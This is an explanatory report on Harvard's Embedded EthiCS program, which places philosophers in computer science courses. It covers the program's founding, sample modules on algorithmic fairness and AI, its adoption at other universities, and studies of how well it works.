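# Embedded EthiCS: Harvard's program for teaching ethics inside computer science courses

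## What is Embedded EthiCS, and what happens in a module?

Embedded EthiCS is a Harvard University program that brings philosophers into computer science courses to teach ethics. The computer scientist Barbara Grosz and the philosopher Alison Simmons founded it in 2017. The "CS" in the name stands for computer science. The ethics teaching is organized into modules, each consisting of one or two class sessions on an ethical question raised by the course material, usually with an assignment. A machine learning class may spend a session on discrimination in hiring software, and a robotics class may spend one on autonomous weapons. Other universities have since adopted the approach under the general name "embedded ethics".

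### The problem the founders saw

The program grew out of a single course, "Intelligent Systems: Design and Ethical Challenges," which Grosz introduced in the fall of 2015. She had worked on artificial intelligence since 1973, and she brought in colleagues from philosophy to teach the course with her. By the second year, about 140 students were competing for 30 places, according to *Embedding ethics in computer science curriculum*, a news article from Harvard's engineering school (SEAS). Harvard Magazine's *Confronting pitfalls of machine learning, artificial intelligence* gives the number of places as 25.

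In one session, Grosz's class discussed Facebook's 2014 experiment, in which the company covertly adjusted users' news feeds to see how this affected their emotions. The students were outraged. Two days later, Grosz had them design a recommender system, software that picks products to show a customer, for a fictional clothing manufacturer, and asked what information they would want to collect. No group mentioned the ethics of collecting it, she recalled in the Harvard Gazette's *Trailblazing initiative marries ethics, tech* (2020). When she taught the course again, only one student reported having thought about ethics, and that student had decided it "didn't seem relevant".

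The slides *Embedded EthiCS* (Grosz, 2023) reproduce the wording of an exercise of this kind, with a fitness company as the client. Students join the "money team" of a social media company, compare two types of recommendation algorithm, and list five features of a user's profile or data that should decide who sees the client's advertisement. The slide does not mention ethics. Working engineers receive their tasks in much the same form, without a reminder to consider ethics. However, an exercise about revenue may steer students towards revenue, and the story is one teacher's recollection, with no comparison group.

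Grosz, Grant and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Embedded EthiCS* that in two elective courses, even students earnestly committed to ethics lost sight of it once they were absorbed in a technical design task. On this diagnosis, the students cared about ethics and had the information they needed, but they were not in the habit of raising ethical questions while designing something.

### Why modules and not a course

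Embedded EthiCS teaches ethics inside computer science courses rather than in a separate course, which would have been the conventional approach. In the Harvard SEAS article, Simmons objected that a stand-alone course can suggest to students that ethics is something to think about after the "real" computer science. Such courses are also mostly electives, so students with no interest in ethics can avoid them. Grosz had read research suggesting that stand-alone courses have little lasting effect on engineers, and she doubted that one more course would satisfy the students who were asking for ethics. Her colleagues in computer science thought the subject important but did not feel qualified to teach it, so the program sends philosophers into their classes instead of giving professors a set of slides.

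The founders call their alternative a distributed pedagogy, in which many courses share the teaching of one subject. In their 2019 article *Embedded EthiCS*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, Grosz and her colleagues conceded that no single course with a module would produce an ethically minded designer, but they expected the effects to compound. The whole design depends on their habituation hypothesis, which is that recurring exposure to ethical reasoning across the curriculum will make students think about ethics by habit when they do technical work.

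The founding story gives the hypothesis less support than it first appears to. Grosz's students forgot about ethics two days after an angry discussion of a closely related case, in a course that covered ethics throughout. Teaching ethical and technical material together did not, at least that week, lead them to consider ethics in their technical work. The founders' answer is to repeat the ethical material in every area of computer science over several years. The anecdote is evidence that students forget, but it doesn't show whether repetition helps.

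Each module trains three skills. Students learn to identify ethical problems in a technology, ideally before anyone builds it. They learn to reason about those problems, alone and with others, using concepts from moral philosophy. They also learn to communicate and defend a position, which Grosz sees as preparation for having to tell colleagues that something is wrong and why. In the clothing exercise, nobody in the room identified the ethical problem, so they never got to use the other two skills.

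### How a module comes together

Work on a module begins before the semester, when the professor and one of the program's philosophers, a doctoral student or postdoctoral fellow, go through the course material together. They look for a topic that naturally raises an ethical question. Choosing it early gives the philosopher time to learn the relevant technical content. The choice also depends on who is taking the course. In *Moral and Professional Responsibility in Computing*, Goetze described planning a fall 2022 module for new doctoral students, some in applied fields and others in highly abstract theory. Goetze chose moral responsibility because a chain of decisions connects even theoretical work to an eventual accident.

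The fellow develops the module with the help of the teaching lab, a weekly meeting of philosophers and computer scientists. The lab exists partly because philosophers worry about their technical knowledge and computer scientists worry about leading a discussion of ethics. Grosz and colleagues found the technical barrier much lower than many philosophers expect. In the pilot, doctoral students in philosophy taught the modules. But the philosophy department needs them for its own courses, so the program came to rely on postdoctoral fellows. By 2023 the lab consisted of one faculty member and a group of postdocs, according to the student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson (2023).

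In class, the philosopher usually introduces a concept or two and then gives students a case. In Goetze's session, for example, students first learned the difference between backward-looking responsibility (who is answerable for a past harm) and forward-looking responsibility (who now has a duty to prevent another). They then received an incomplete chain of events, running from machine learning theory through computer vision to a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian. In small groups, they added the missing decision-makers and argued over which of them were responsible in either sense. The class then compared answers and, according to Goetze, disagreed productively.

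David Grant, a former fellow, told the Harvard Gazette that it is unusually hard to get students to take part in computer science courses because extensive discussion is rare there. Students also expect problems to have one correct answer. The fellows therefore tell them that some ethical questions are controversial, and demonstrate how to reason about one before asking students to try.

Students then complete an assignment, which may be a short essay, a design task, or a question in the regular problem set. The philosopher writes it and plans how to assess it. Depending on class size, the philosopher, the course's teaching assistants, or the students themselves grade it. The founders came to think the assignment matters more than its size suggests. In the 2019 article *Embedded EthiCS*, they reported that it matters that the professor helps design the module, attends and takes part in the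 session, counts the assignment toward the course grade, even slightly, and mentions ethical issues at other points in the term. Students see these as evidence that the professor considers ethics part of the course. The founders also found that modules go better when students already care about the issue, such as privacy, and when the session includes short exercises.

Practice has not always met those conditions. Goetze's seminar had no room for another graded assignment, so students wrote a brief reflection at the end of class. Wells (2023), in *Thinking Responsibly About AI Systems*, recorded no assignment for a fall 2021 module in the undergraduate AI course. Students may also put little effort into graded work. One student wrote in The Harvard Crimson about dashing off the 400-word essay for a module in CS 51, a programming course, by answering that an engineer who foresees harm from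 a design choice should not make that choice. The student complained that the module had given them a sense of being responsible but no tools for foreseeing or preventing harm. This is one person's experience of one module, but it shows that a student can satisfy a short essay prompt with a truism.

Philosophers do most of the work. One fellow can handle modules in three to four courses a term, working 14 to 20 hours a week. Over a thirteen-week term, that is between 45 and 87 hours per module, for one or two class meetings. The professor typically spends about three hours. This division makes the program easy for a busy professor to accept, but it also limits the program's growth to the number of philosophers it can pay.

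### The machine learning module

The pilot ran in 14 courses from spring 2017 to spring 2018. Its best-documented module on AI is the one for CS 181, the undergraduate machine learning course. Kate Vredenburgh, then a doctoral student in philosophy, created it for Finale Doshi-Velez's class.

The session opened with theories of what makes discrimination wrong. Lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, in which a decision-maker treats people differently because of their race or another protected trait, from disparate impact, in which a seemingly neutral rule burdens one group more than others. Two moral views underlie these legal terms. Anti-classification theories hold that the wrong is sorting people by the protected trait, while anti-subordination theories hold that it is maintaining a group's disadvantage through practices, whatever criteria they use.

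Students then applied the theories to a case in which a major retailer uses an algorithm to predict which applicants for sales jobs will succeed, and the algorithm recommends fewer African American than white applicants. The procedure has a sound business rationale but is also the product of historical injustice. A retailer that never looks at race can defend itself on an anti-classification view, but that defense doesn't address the anti-subordination objection that the system passes an old disadvantage on to new applicants. Better engineering may not help, because a learning algorithm works by finding correlations that predict the outcome. Where past injustice has produced those correlations, a more accurate model may reproduce the inequality more faithfully.

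The class moved from hiring to COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica analyzed the tool and found it biased against Black defendants because, among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants had been labeled high-risk more often than white defendants. The company behind the tool replied that a high score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for defendants of either race. The class examined why both claims can be true.

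The explanation is a theorem that Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan published in 2016. They considered three conditions one might want a risk score to meet. A given score should correspond to the same probability of reoffending in every group, people who will reoffend should receive the same average score in every group, and so should people who will not. They proved that no score can meet all three unless it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate.

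A simplified example, with yes-or-no flags and numbers invented for this report, shows the mechanism. Two groups have 100 people each, with 50 future reoffenders in group A and 20 in group B. The tool seems even-handed because, in both groups, it finds 80% of the reoffenders and 80% of its flags are correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags (80%) | 40 | 16 |
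| All flags (80% of them correct) | 50 | 20 |
| Wrong flags | 10 | 4 |
| People who will not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| Share of those wrongly flagged | 20% | 5% |

An innocent member of group A is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as an innocent member of group B. This gap follows from the arithmetic, even though no one built it into the tool. If *r* is the share of a group that will reoffend, *t* the share of reoffenders the tool finds, and *p* the share of its flags that are correct, then the rate of wrong flags among the innocent is *t* × (1 − *p*)/*p* × *r*/(1 − *r*). If *t* and *p* are equal across the groups, any difference in *r* makes this rate differ too. Removing the gap therefore means letting *t* or *p* differ between the groups. For example, if the tool also wrongly flagged 20% of the innocent people in group B, which is 16 people, while still finding 16 reoffenders, only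 half of its flags in that group would be correct.

So a designer has to decide which kind of unfairness is worse, and more data will not settle that. In the assignment, students had to make this decision in the role of software engineers for the Department of Labor. They had to design a hiring algorithm that would reduce disparate impact while producing good outcomes in the labor market, and then defend their choices. The assignment requires all three skills, and it is much harder to answer with a truism than the CS 51 essay.

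Later fellows rebuilt the module around other cases. The program's public repository includes the 2019–20 version, *Machine Learning, Policing, and Discrimination* (Embedded EthiCS, 2023). For spring 2023, *Bias in Machine Learning Design* (Pope, 2024) examined an algorithm that American health systems used to decide which patients should get extra care. Its developers had used predicted costs as a stand-in for patients' needs. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the algorithm underestimated how much care Black patients needed.

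Pope did not reveal this at the start. Students first discussed which sources of information they would use to find the neediest patients, such as insurance claims, medical records, or facts about housing and income, and then learned how a reasonable choice had gone wrong. Grosz's clothing exercise follows a similar order, except that here a philosopher is present to point out what the class overlooked. In the problem set that followed, which used a fictional drug trial, students compared regression models and looked for distortions in how the trial recruited its participants. By then every problem set in the course had a section on broader impacts, and Pope found that students with that practice could cover more ground, which is slight evidence, from one course, in favor of habituation.

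### The AI modules today

The pilot included three AI topics: machine learning and discrimination, machines and moral decision-making (in the introductory AI course), and robots and work (in the robotics course). The range has since widened. In November 2025, the Harvard Gazette's *Technically, it's possible. Ethically, it's complicated* described a year with new emphasis on AI. In "Planning and Learning Methods in AI", Pope led a discussion of a 2023 San Francisco crash in which a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a self-driving car, which then dragged her 20 feet while trying to pull over. Students considered how to design and train a system for a collision it cannot avoid. A class on natural-language processing debated the responsibilities of companies that make chatbots, and robotics students again discussed automation and jobs.

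A module, unlike a semester-long course, is small enough to replace from one year to the next, so its topic can change with the technology. In the advanced computer vision course, the fall 2021 module covered face recognition (Donohue, 2023, *Facial Recognition*). By about 2024 it covered deepfakes, and students examined how the technology that fabricates images might also help authenticate real ones.

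CS50, Harvard's very large introductory course, required a different format because a discussion among the full class is hardly possible. Cochran's *Cultivating Moral Imagination with Value Sensitive Design* describes the spring 2022 version, which had four brief "mini-modules" during the term and one longer session before the final project. The week 5 mini-module raised an ethical question about a technical detail, the choice of a data structure. A digital assistant often fails to recognize its wake word when the speaker has an accent, and sometimes switches on by accident. The quickest fix is to record snippets of users' speech for human reviewers, and students had to choose how to store them. A linked list is faster to build but keeps whole phrases, which is worse for privacy. A trie stores the speech in separate syllables, which makes individuals harder to identify, but it takes longer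 to build, and in the meantime people with accents keep struggling with the product. For the final project, students answered written questions about whom their program might affect, directly or indirectly, and what could go wrong if many people used it.

More recently, the philosophers and CS50's staff have added short explainers and reflection questions to the problem sets. An assignment to build a website includes a note on accessibility for people with disabilities. In another, on filtering images and recovering lost files, students explain why someone might need to blur a picture and describe a case in which recovering data would violate a person's privacy. David Malan, who teaches the course, told the Harvard Gazette that he wants students to have thought about such issues before a manager asks them to build something questionable. Written questions can reach everyone in a huge course,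 but they leave out live argument with other people, which was half of the reasoning skill as the founders defined it.

None of these modules is mainly about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, or about the loss of human control over such systems. The closest is a spring 2020 robotics module by Lyndal Grant (2023), which, according to Bemidji State University's *The Ethics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an outside review, was about whether it is morally acceptable to deploy such weapons in combat. Wells's entry mentions alignment as background. The AI course had already held a lecture on value alignment, so Wells used the module to practice a general method on software that predicts child abuse. Students listed the people the software affects, asked how it might harm them, disrespect them or treat them unjustly, and looked for places to intervene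 in its data, design and deployment. The last agenda item was whether to build such a system at all. Harvard teaches alignment at length in a separate graduate course, which Barak (2025), in *CS 2881R*, described as covering both the technical challenges of AI safety and its effects on society.

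## How far has the approach spread, and what did other universities change?

In spring 2017, one doctoral student in philosophy wrote the first modules, for four Harvard courses. Two doctoral students added ten more courses over the next academic year, completing the 14-course pilot. By spring 2023, the program had reached 9,500 students through 47 courses, according to *Teaching Responsible Computer Science* (2023), a news article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI.

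Those totals appear to be cumulative, because the yearly figure is much smaller. Basl, Creel and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Philosophers and Embedded Ethics*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, that Harvard typically runs modules in 24 courses a year. The program was already close to that size in 2018–19, when it planned modules in nine courses for the fall and, as The Harvard Crimson reported, ran them in a dozen in the spring. Most of the growth in the yearly number of courses therefore came in the first two years.

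Limited staffing, rather than lack of interest, probably explains the plateau. In the early days, Grosz and Simmons had to work hard to persuade professors to give up class time. By November 2025, professors wanted more modules than the program could run, its director, Matthew Kopec, told the Harvard Gazette. He attributed the change to ChatGPT. Basl and colleagues report that the program has recently had a permanent director and up to four full-time postdocs. Four postdocs who each handle three courses a term can cover exactly 24 courses a year.

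### How the approach reached other universities

The founders wanted other universities to use their modules, so they put the materials online for free. A $150,000 grant helped develop the online repository and add computer science postdocs to the teaching lab, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Embedded EthiCS wins $150,000 grant* (2019). Stanford and the University of Toronto now have repositories too. With these, a new program doesn't have to write every case and assignment itself, but it still needs someone to lead the discussion.

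Harvard has also directly helped Stanford, Toronto, the Technion in Israel and the University of Nebraska–Lincoln start programs. Kopec told the Harvard Gazette that a week of training can give a team what it needs to start. He recommends modules partly because a university can add them to existing courses quickly, without first hiring faculty or getting a new course approved.

With funding from the National Science Foundation, Harvard extended this help to universities with fewer resources. Nine members of the Computing Alliance of Hispanic-Serving Institutions, including New Mexico State University and two California State University campuses, piloted ethics teaching focused on AI. The University of Texas at El Paso (UTEP) received $995,830 for the project, with an end date of April 2026, according to UTEP's *CUE-M* (2024). The project draws on both Harvard's and Northeastern's programs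 and pairs philosophy professors with computer science professors.

Staff have also carried the method between universities. Meica Magnani worked in Harvard's program before joining Northeastern's. Kathleen Creel, Stanford's first fellow, also moved to Northeastern, and Kopec was first author on Northeastern's evaluation before he directed Harvard's program. The programs are therefore less independent of one another than they may appear.

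Some programs began in other ways. Georgetown's grew out of a donor-funded pilot in which faculty from across campus applied for help with ethical questions in their courses, according to Georgetown Ethics Lab's *Embedded Ethics Program*. Northeastern started its modules in 2019 with a grant from the Responsible Computer Science Challenge, a $2.4 million competition backed by Mozilla and three other funders. Harvard received $150,000 from the same competition. Northeastern designed and staffed its program itself, but Basl and colleagues, most of whom work there, credit Harvard with inspiring embedded ethics in its modern form.

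Mozilla's grants are a poor measure of how far Harvard's model has spread, because they paid for many kinds of teaching. The Mozilla Foundation described role-playing exercises at Georgia Tech and Georgia State about self-driving buses, and a collection at Colby and Bowdoin of films and stories about computing ethics. A later American round gave 15 institutions a total of $2,225,000, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Announces 15 New Responsible Computing Challenge Awardees in the US*. Other grants went to universities in India and Kenya.

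Embedding has not replaced stand-alone ethics courses. *Multiple Approaches for Teaching Responsible Computing* (Doore, Trim and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 500 American computer science degree programs, about half of which required a course on technology and ethics. Some universities use both. Stanford, for example, had taught computer ethics courses for decades before it added embedded modules.

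### Four versions compared

Stanford launched its program in fall 2020, initially using Harvard's name for it. A member of HAI's advisory board funded the program, according to Stanford HAI's *Building an Ethical Computational Mindset* (2020). Creel, who had studied both computer science and philosophy, worked with nine courses in two years. She spread ethics through lectures, labs and assignments, sometimes for only one minute or five at a time.

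Stanford News' *How a new program at Stanford is embedding ethics into computer science* describes one of her assignments for an algorithms course. Students wrote an algorithm to choose warehouse locations for a distributor and decide which customers would get one-day delivery. An algorithm that optimized for existing demand and efficient driving routes left out Black neighborhoods that had suffered redlining, the historical practice of denying loans to residents of certain areas. Students then had to write another algorithm that balanced cost against even coverage. Unlike in Grosz's clothing exercise, students cannot finish the task without considering ethics. But because the assignment points out the problem, it cannot show whether students would have noticed it themselves.

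The table compares Stanford's version with three others. The scale figures count different things, so they do not rank the programs.

| | Harvard | Stanford | Toronto | Northeastern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who teaches | Mainly philosophy postdocs | Postdocs from philosophy, computer science and other fields | Computer scientists and philosophers together | Permanent joint faculty in philosophy and computer science |
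| Length of a module | One or two class sessions, usually with an assignment | At least one lecture and one assignment | Two class hours, plus preparation and graded work | One or two sessions of 100 minutes |
| Common framework | None | None named | None named | Values Analysis in Design |
| Required introductory course | None | None named | None named | Yes |
| Scale | 24 courses a year (2025) | Nine courses in the first two years | Over 10,000 enrollments a year | Five courses with 431 students (fall 2021) |

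### Toronto: two disciplines in the classroom

The computer scientist Sheila McIlraith proposed the University of Toronto's program after the university founded its Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society in 2019, and she cited Harvard's program as a model. The university's *Pilot program embeds ethics into U of T undergraduate CS courses* reports that Grosz and her Harvard colleague Jeff Behrends advised the team. The pilot reached 400 students in its first year. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Embedded Ethics Education Initiative*, the program now has more than 10,000 enrollments a year, mostly in computer science but also in subjects such as ecology and geography.

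Enrollment figures count a student who encounters modules in three courses three times. Toronto wants its computer science students to have at least one module every year, so the same student may be counted repeatedly. Totals elsewhere call for similar caution. The Mozilla Foundation credited its first group of grantees with reaching more than 15,000 students, but in the same article credited Berkeley alone with 20,000.

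At Toronto, computer science and philosophy faculty design and teach each module together, whereas at Harvard a philosopher leads it. In a machine learning course, students learn how recommender systems work and then discuss whether such a system should maximize the satisfaction of users' preferences or something else, such as their well-being or the diversity of what they see. After a computer scientist explains how to optimize for a target, a philosopher can ask why satisfying a preference might not be good for the person who has it.

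Joint teaching builds in the faculty involvement that the founders of Harvard's program found so important. It also requires more of the computer scientists than Harvard's program does. Steve Engels, who teaches video game design at Toronto, found that a module on addiction fitted naturally with his lecture on the psychological techniques that make games compelling. He said in the University of Toronto's *Initiative trains U of T students to integrate ethical considerations* that the module made students confront their role in gaming addiction.

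Toronto also changed how students argue. Its modules use fictional stakeholders with names, pictures and backstories, so students can explore a position without presenting it as their own. McIlraith thinks arguing for someone else's view encourages empathy. The method may well bring more students into the discussion, but it gives them less practice at voicing their own objections, which was one of Grosz's aims.

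### Northeastern: permanent teachers and one framework

Northeastern has no doctoral program in philosophy, so it has no philosophy doctoral students to teach or grade modules. After a pilot with postdocs, it hired two philosophers, Magnani and Vance Ricks, for permanent teaching positions shared between philosophy and computer science. Their modules count as one course in each semester's teaching load. *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (Kopec, Magnani and colleagues, 2022) reports that the two taught modules in seven sections of five courses in fall 2021.

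All of these modules use a framework called Values Analysis in Design. It comes from Value Sensitive Design, an established method for building human values into technology through conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. Northeastern's philosophers concentrate on the conceptual part. Students list the people a technology affects, including those who never use it, and work out what each group has at stake and where their interests or values conflict. They then look for changes in design or policy that would reduce the conflict.

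The framework targets beliefs that the Northeastern team often met in class. Many students thought that technology is a neutral tool and only its users can do wrong with it. Others accepted that design raises moral questions but left them to a compliance department, assumed that anything legal is acceptable, or expected a technical solution to every moral problem. Each of these beliefs gives a student a reason to ignore ethics while designing something. The founders of Harvard's program instead attributed the problem to forgetting. If Northeastern is right, some students need to change their minds before they can form a habit of considering ethics.

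In the AI course, Magnani began with the Moral Machine, an online project that asks people whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Students discussed its dilemmas and asked whether a survey of people's intuitions is a good guide to how cars should behave. They then tried the framework as an alternative, identifying the people affected by self-driving cars and suggesting ways to reduce the conflicts between them. The next session covered bias in automated decisions. For homework, students spent about an hour analyzing an AI application, such as autonomous weapons or care robots, and described the worst that could happen if it became widely used.

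Ricks's machine learning module partly overlapped with Harvard's. Students designed a hiring procedure in an online game and checked whether it treated applicants fairly and produced fair outcomes. The module also examined reasons to reject some models even if they predict perfectly, a case to which the fairness theorem in Harvard's module does not apply.

Students at Northeastern take an introductory course on the ethics of technology before the modules, then practice the same method in successive technical courses. Harvard's program has no such course and leaves the choice of ideas open, so a student might study theories of discrimination in one class and moral responsibility in another. If the aim is to form a habit, repeating one procedure seems a more direct way to do it, but it gives students a narrower view of ethics. Kopec and colleagues acknowledged that the framework may push central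 questions of ethical theory into the background. Students can also start to follow a familiar procedure mechanically.

Northeastern's staffing also has drawbacks. Computer science teaching assistants graded the homework with the philosophers' rubrics, and Kopec and colleagues thought their assignments were probably more modest than those elsewhere. During the pandemic, the philosophers built some modules with little input from the courses' instructors, so the program had permanent teachers but temporarily lacked the close collaboration that defines Toronto's program.

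### What philosophers gain, and what the work demands

Basl and colleagues wrote their post to persuade other philosophers to join in. They argued that medicine, law and aviation have established norms for handling ethical problems, which can leave philosophers little room to contribute to ethics teaching there. Most of computing has no such norms. An engineer who must choose between two measures of fairness has no agreed procedure to follow, so skill in ethical reasoning is especially useful.

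They also listed practical benefits. Grants can fund postdocs and release faculty from other teaching, and contact with computer scientists can lead to joint research. At Northeastern, more than 200 students are taking a combined major in computer science and philosophy. Basl and colleagues do not credit the modules directly for that number, but they say the relationship built through the modules brought the resources for the major. But philosophers have to learn enough computer science to address a course's actual content, choose goals that suit it, and win over students who did not sign up for philosophy. All seven contributors to the post work in such programs, and they describe places where the effort succeeded.

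### What limits the spread

Money is the most obvious constraint. For 2026–27, Stanford advertised three to four fellowships at $80,000 a year, with fellows spending half their time on the program, according to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Application Process for Embedded Ethics Fellowship*. At Harvard's pace of three or four courses a term, that comes to roughly $5,000 to $6,700 in salary per module. This is much cheaper than hiring a new professor, but the expense recurs every year and grants run out. Harvard's $150,000 would pay for less than two years of one full-time fellow at Stanford's rate. Even if the whole NSF award had been split equally among the nine Hispanic-serving institutions, each would have received about $110,000.

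Suitable teachers are also scarce. Many universities have no doctoral students in philosophy, and postdocs leave after a year or two. Stanford has widened its search to people with doctorates in fields such as law, political science and computer science, and favors applicants with a computing background. Its two incoming fellows for 2026–27 are a philosopher with a master's degree in computer science and a computer scientist who studies computing education, according to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Welcome 2026-27 Postdoctoral Fellows*.

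Harvard has tested another solution, in which computer science instructors lead well-developed modules with a postdoc's help. This would let each philosopher cover more courses. However, the founders wrote in *Embedded EthiCS* in 2018 that having a philosopher in the room to answer questions was essential, so the program would have to find out how much of a philosopher's help a class needs.

Even a university with money and philosophers has to get two departments to work together, because computer science controls the courses and another department usually employs the ethicists, often in a different division with its own budget. Someone has to decide who pays and whether a module counts toward a professor's teaching load. Northeastern settled both questions by creating joint positions, which required a permanent commitment from two departments. Outside pressure to make such a commitment may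 be weak. In interviews that Doore and colleagues cite, computer science chairs and faculty pointed to accreditors and national academies when explaining why their departments did not spend more time and money training faculty to teach ethics.

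## What have evaluations found?

The evidence so far on whether the modules work comes mainly from surveys in which students describe their own interest, attitudes and confidence, and their answers are mostly favorable. Few researchers have tried to find out whether students think about ethics when they design something, which is much harder to study.

### Harvard's pilot survey

The Harvard team gave students a short survey after each session of the pilot. The founders reported in *Embedded EthiCS* that over 80% agreed the session was interesting in every course, and over 90% did in five courses. In all but two classes, more than 80% said they would be interested in learning more about ethics in future computer science courses. A quarter of the students added comments, most of them enthusiastic. Some wanted more depth or background, and one pointed out that two modules overlapped. Professors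 said they had learned from the modules and found them only a modest burden.

These results helped justify continuing the program, but they measure satisfaction. A student can enjoy a debate about hiring algorithms and still forget about ethics two days later, as Grosz's students did after their discussion of Facebook. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a paper about how computer science students weigh ethics when looking for jobs, reports 85% agreement across the courses with a survey statement that "the ethics guest lecture" had increased students' interest in the moral issues discussed. This comes closer to measuring an effect, but students had to judge from memory how interested they had been before, and people who have just enjoyed a class may overestimate how much it changed them.

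The founders did not expect surveys before and after a single course to be informative, because each module is a small intervention by design. They wanted to measure the effect over years, as students finished their degrees and even later in their careers, and to compare it with other approaches. This follows from the habituation hypothesis, which is about the combined effect of many modules. It also meant that the program began without an early test that could show it was failing.

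The founders' articles report no follow-up of graduates. In 2023, six years after the first modules, Lattman, in *What's Going On With Embedded EthiCS?*, quoted Simmons as saying that success would take time to measure because the proof would be in Harvard students' work in industry. Most of the public evidence about Harvard's own students still appears to be satisfaction surveys and individual opinions.

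### What some Harvard students thought

Some of those opinions are much less favorable than the survey results. Lattman, the student who rushed through the CS 51 essay, saw around 50 people at the module session, in a course with nearly 200 students. The timing may explain some of the absences, since the session came two days after the midterm exam. Students were expected to attend but did not have to.

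Low attendance also makes a satisfaction survey harder to interpret, since students who skip a session are unlikely to rate it. If 50 out of 200 students attend and 80% of them find the session interesting, that is 40 students, or a fifth of the class. The 150 who didn't attend may have been busy, or they may have expected to be bored.

Naomi Bashkansky, a computer science student involved in Harvard's AI Safety Team, told Lattman that the lecturers seemed to underestimate students. She said students could often tell in advance what the correct answer would be, such as not harming a particular group. Alexander Pedersen, another computer science student, thought his first module was really good and the later ones almost "funny-bad". He noticed a gap in many of the philosophers' technical knowledge. He had wanted the module in his machine learning course to examine how biased data affects a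 system's predictions, but remembered only a philosophical concept and a flow chart.

The program would need harder ethical questions to address Bashkansky's complaint and philosophers who know more computer science to address Pedersen's. The founders had found the technical barrier to a productive discussion lower than many philosophers feared, but students who have spent weeks on the technical material may set a higher standard.

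Other students liked the modules. Amy Zhou said they made her think about the world in different ways, although she doubted that philosophical debates could be settled in time for practical decisions. Annabel Lowe, who was also taking CS 51, enjoyed the connection to the real world. Salil Vadhan, who taught CS 120, had the impression that students welcomed a break from nonstop technical material. He also set a homework problem in which they modeled some of the module's ideas of fairness mathematically. Simmons described the feedback to the program as "extremely positive".

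Lattman quoted four students, far too few to establish how common their views are. The article's subtitle, which claims that few students take the program seriously, therefore goes further than the interviews support. Still, Bashkansky cared enough about the subject to lie awake thinking about the program the night before her interview. She found its questions too easy, a disappointment that a high average rating may not show.

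### Toronto's test of confidence

The University of Toronto ran the kind of before-and-after comparison that Harvard's founders had set aside. In the winter term of 2021, it added two modules to a second-level programming course for computer science majors. The modules covered contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic, a topic that sets privacy against public health. Each student argued for the viewpoint of an assigned stakeholder, such as a health professional, and completed a short writing assignment worth 1% of the course grade. Students in a different second-level programming course, which had no modules, were the comparison group.

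At the start and end of the study, both groups answered six questions about their interest in ethical issues in technology and their confidence that they could deal with such issues (self-efficacy). The highest possible score was 42. The scores below come from a reader's summary of the study, *Notes on "Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses"*.

| | Students | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
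| With two modules | 217 | 28.14 | 32.39 | +4.25 |
| Without modules | 624 | 27.87 | 28.21 | +0.34 |

Students who took the modules gained about 3.9 points more than those who did not. That is about 0.6 of a standard deviation, a sizable effect for two modules. It is like moving from 4.7 to 5.4 out of seven on a single question.

The comparison group makes this much better evidence than a satisfaction survey. The two groups started at nearly the same level, and an outside event, such as a scandal in the news, should have affected both. But the team did not assign students to the groups at random, and the groups differed in other ways. The comparison group had higher shares of women (38%, versus 24% in the group with modules) and first-generation university students (15% versus 6%). Students who had chosen to major in computer science might also have responded more strongly to the modules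 than the others would have. And the second module took place in week 12, near the end of the term, so the final scores may partly reflect how fresh it was in students' minds.

Students who gave a high answer to one of the six questions tended to give high answers to the rest, so the scale is a fairly reliable measure of how students see themselves. This does not establish that a student who scores 35 would spot a problem that a student who scores 25 would miss.

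Two modules clearly changed students' scores on Toronto's confidence scale, although the founders of Harvard's program had doubted that a test within one course would be useful. Modules may have stronger effects than the founders expected, or confidence may be easier to change than the habits they cared about.

### Do more modules help?

The Toronto team then studied students who had modules in several courses, which bears more directly on the habituation hypothesis. According to the abstract of this 2023 study in the Embedded Ethics Education Initiative's *Publications and Presentations*, "more is not necessarily better". A modest number of modules spaced over a degree may be enough to sustain students' positive attitudes and confidence.

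*Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* reports that the benefit of a first module appeared again, so the 2022 result was probably not a fluke. Taking several modules in the same semester did not raise students' confidence further. Scores fell between semesters, and new modules brought them back to their earlier level.

On this scale, students who took several modules within a semester did not score higher than those who took one. Later modules seem to have restored an effect that had faded rather than added to it. That is still a reason to repeat ethics teaching throughout a degree, as Harvard does, but it suggests that a university would gain little by giving the same students two or three modules in one term. This is useful for planning a program whose philosophers can each handle only three or four courses.

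However, the founders' hypothesis is about habit, and the Toronto study measured interest and confidence. Students might get better at noticing ethical problems with each module while their confidence stays the same, or even falls as they learn how difficult the problems are. Pope's impression of students with regular practice hints at a growing skill that measures of interest and confidence might not detect. The Toronto result counts against a compounding effect on confidence but doesn't show whether the modules build a habit.

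### From the classroom to internships

Toronto's third study, published in 2024, followed students into industrial and research placements. The team examined whether the modules led students to learn more about ethics on their own, made them better at recognizing ethical issues at work, and, in the students' opinion, helped them handle those issues. According to the Embedded Ethics Education Initiative, the results suggest that modules can have these effects, although the team calls for further research. The abstract does not include the size of the effects.

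In a University of Toronto article about a teaching award, Diane Horton, who leads the program's assessment work, said there was evidence that students were "better able to identify ethical issues arising in their work" and that modules in only one or two courses had inspired them to learn more.

The Schwartz Reisman Institute quotes some of the students. One added accessibility features that nobody had asked for, at their own expense. Another, working as a data engineer, recognized that some of the data was personal and might not have been collected ethically, and handled it more carefully. A third had found the language to express concerns precisely.

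If these accounts are accurate, they describe students using the skills that Harvard's founders wanted to teach, without a teacher present. The data engineer noticed a problem during ordinary technical work, which none of the groups in Grosz's clothing exercise had managed. But a program chooses its testimonials, and students may credit a module with something they would have done anyway. Supervisors could help check these accounts by reporting whether an intern raised a concern and what happened next. The institute describes a continuing multi-year study of both classes and placements, which has a control group but still relies on student surveys.

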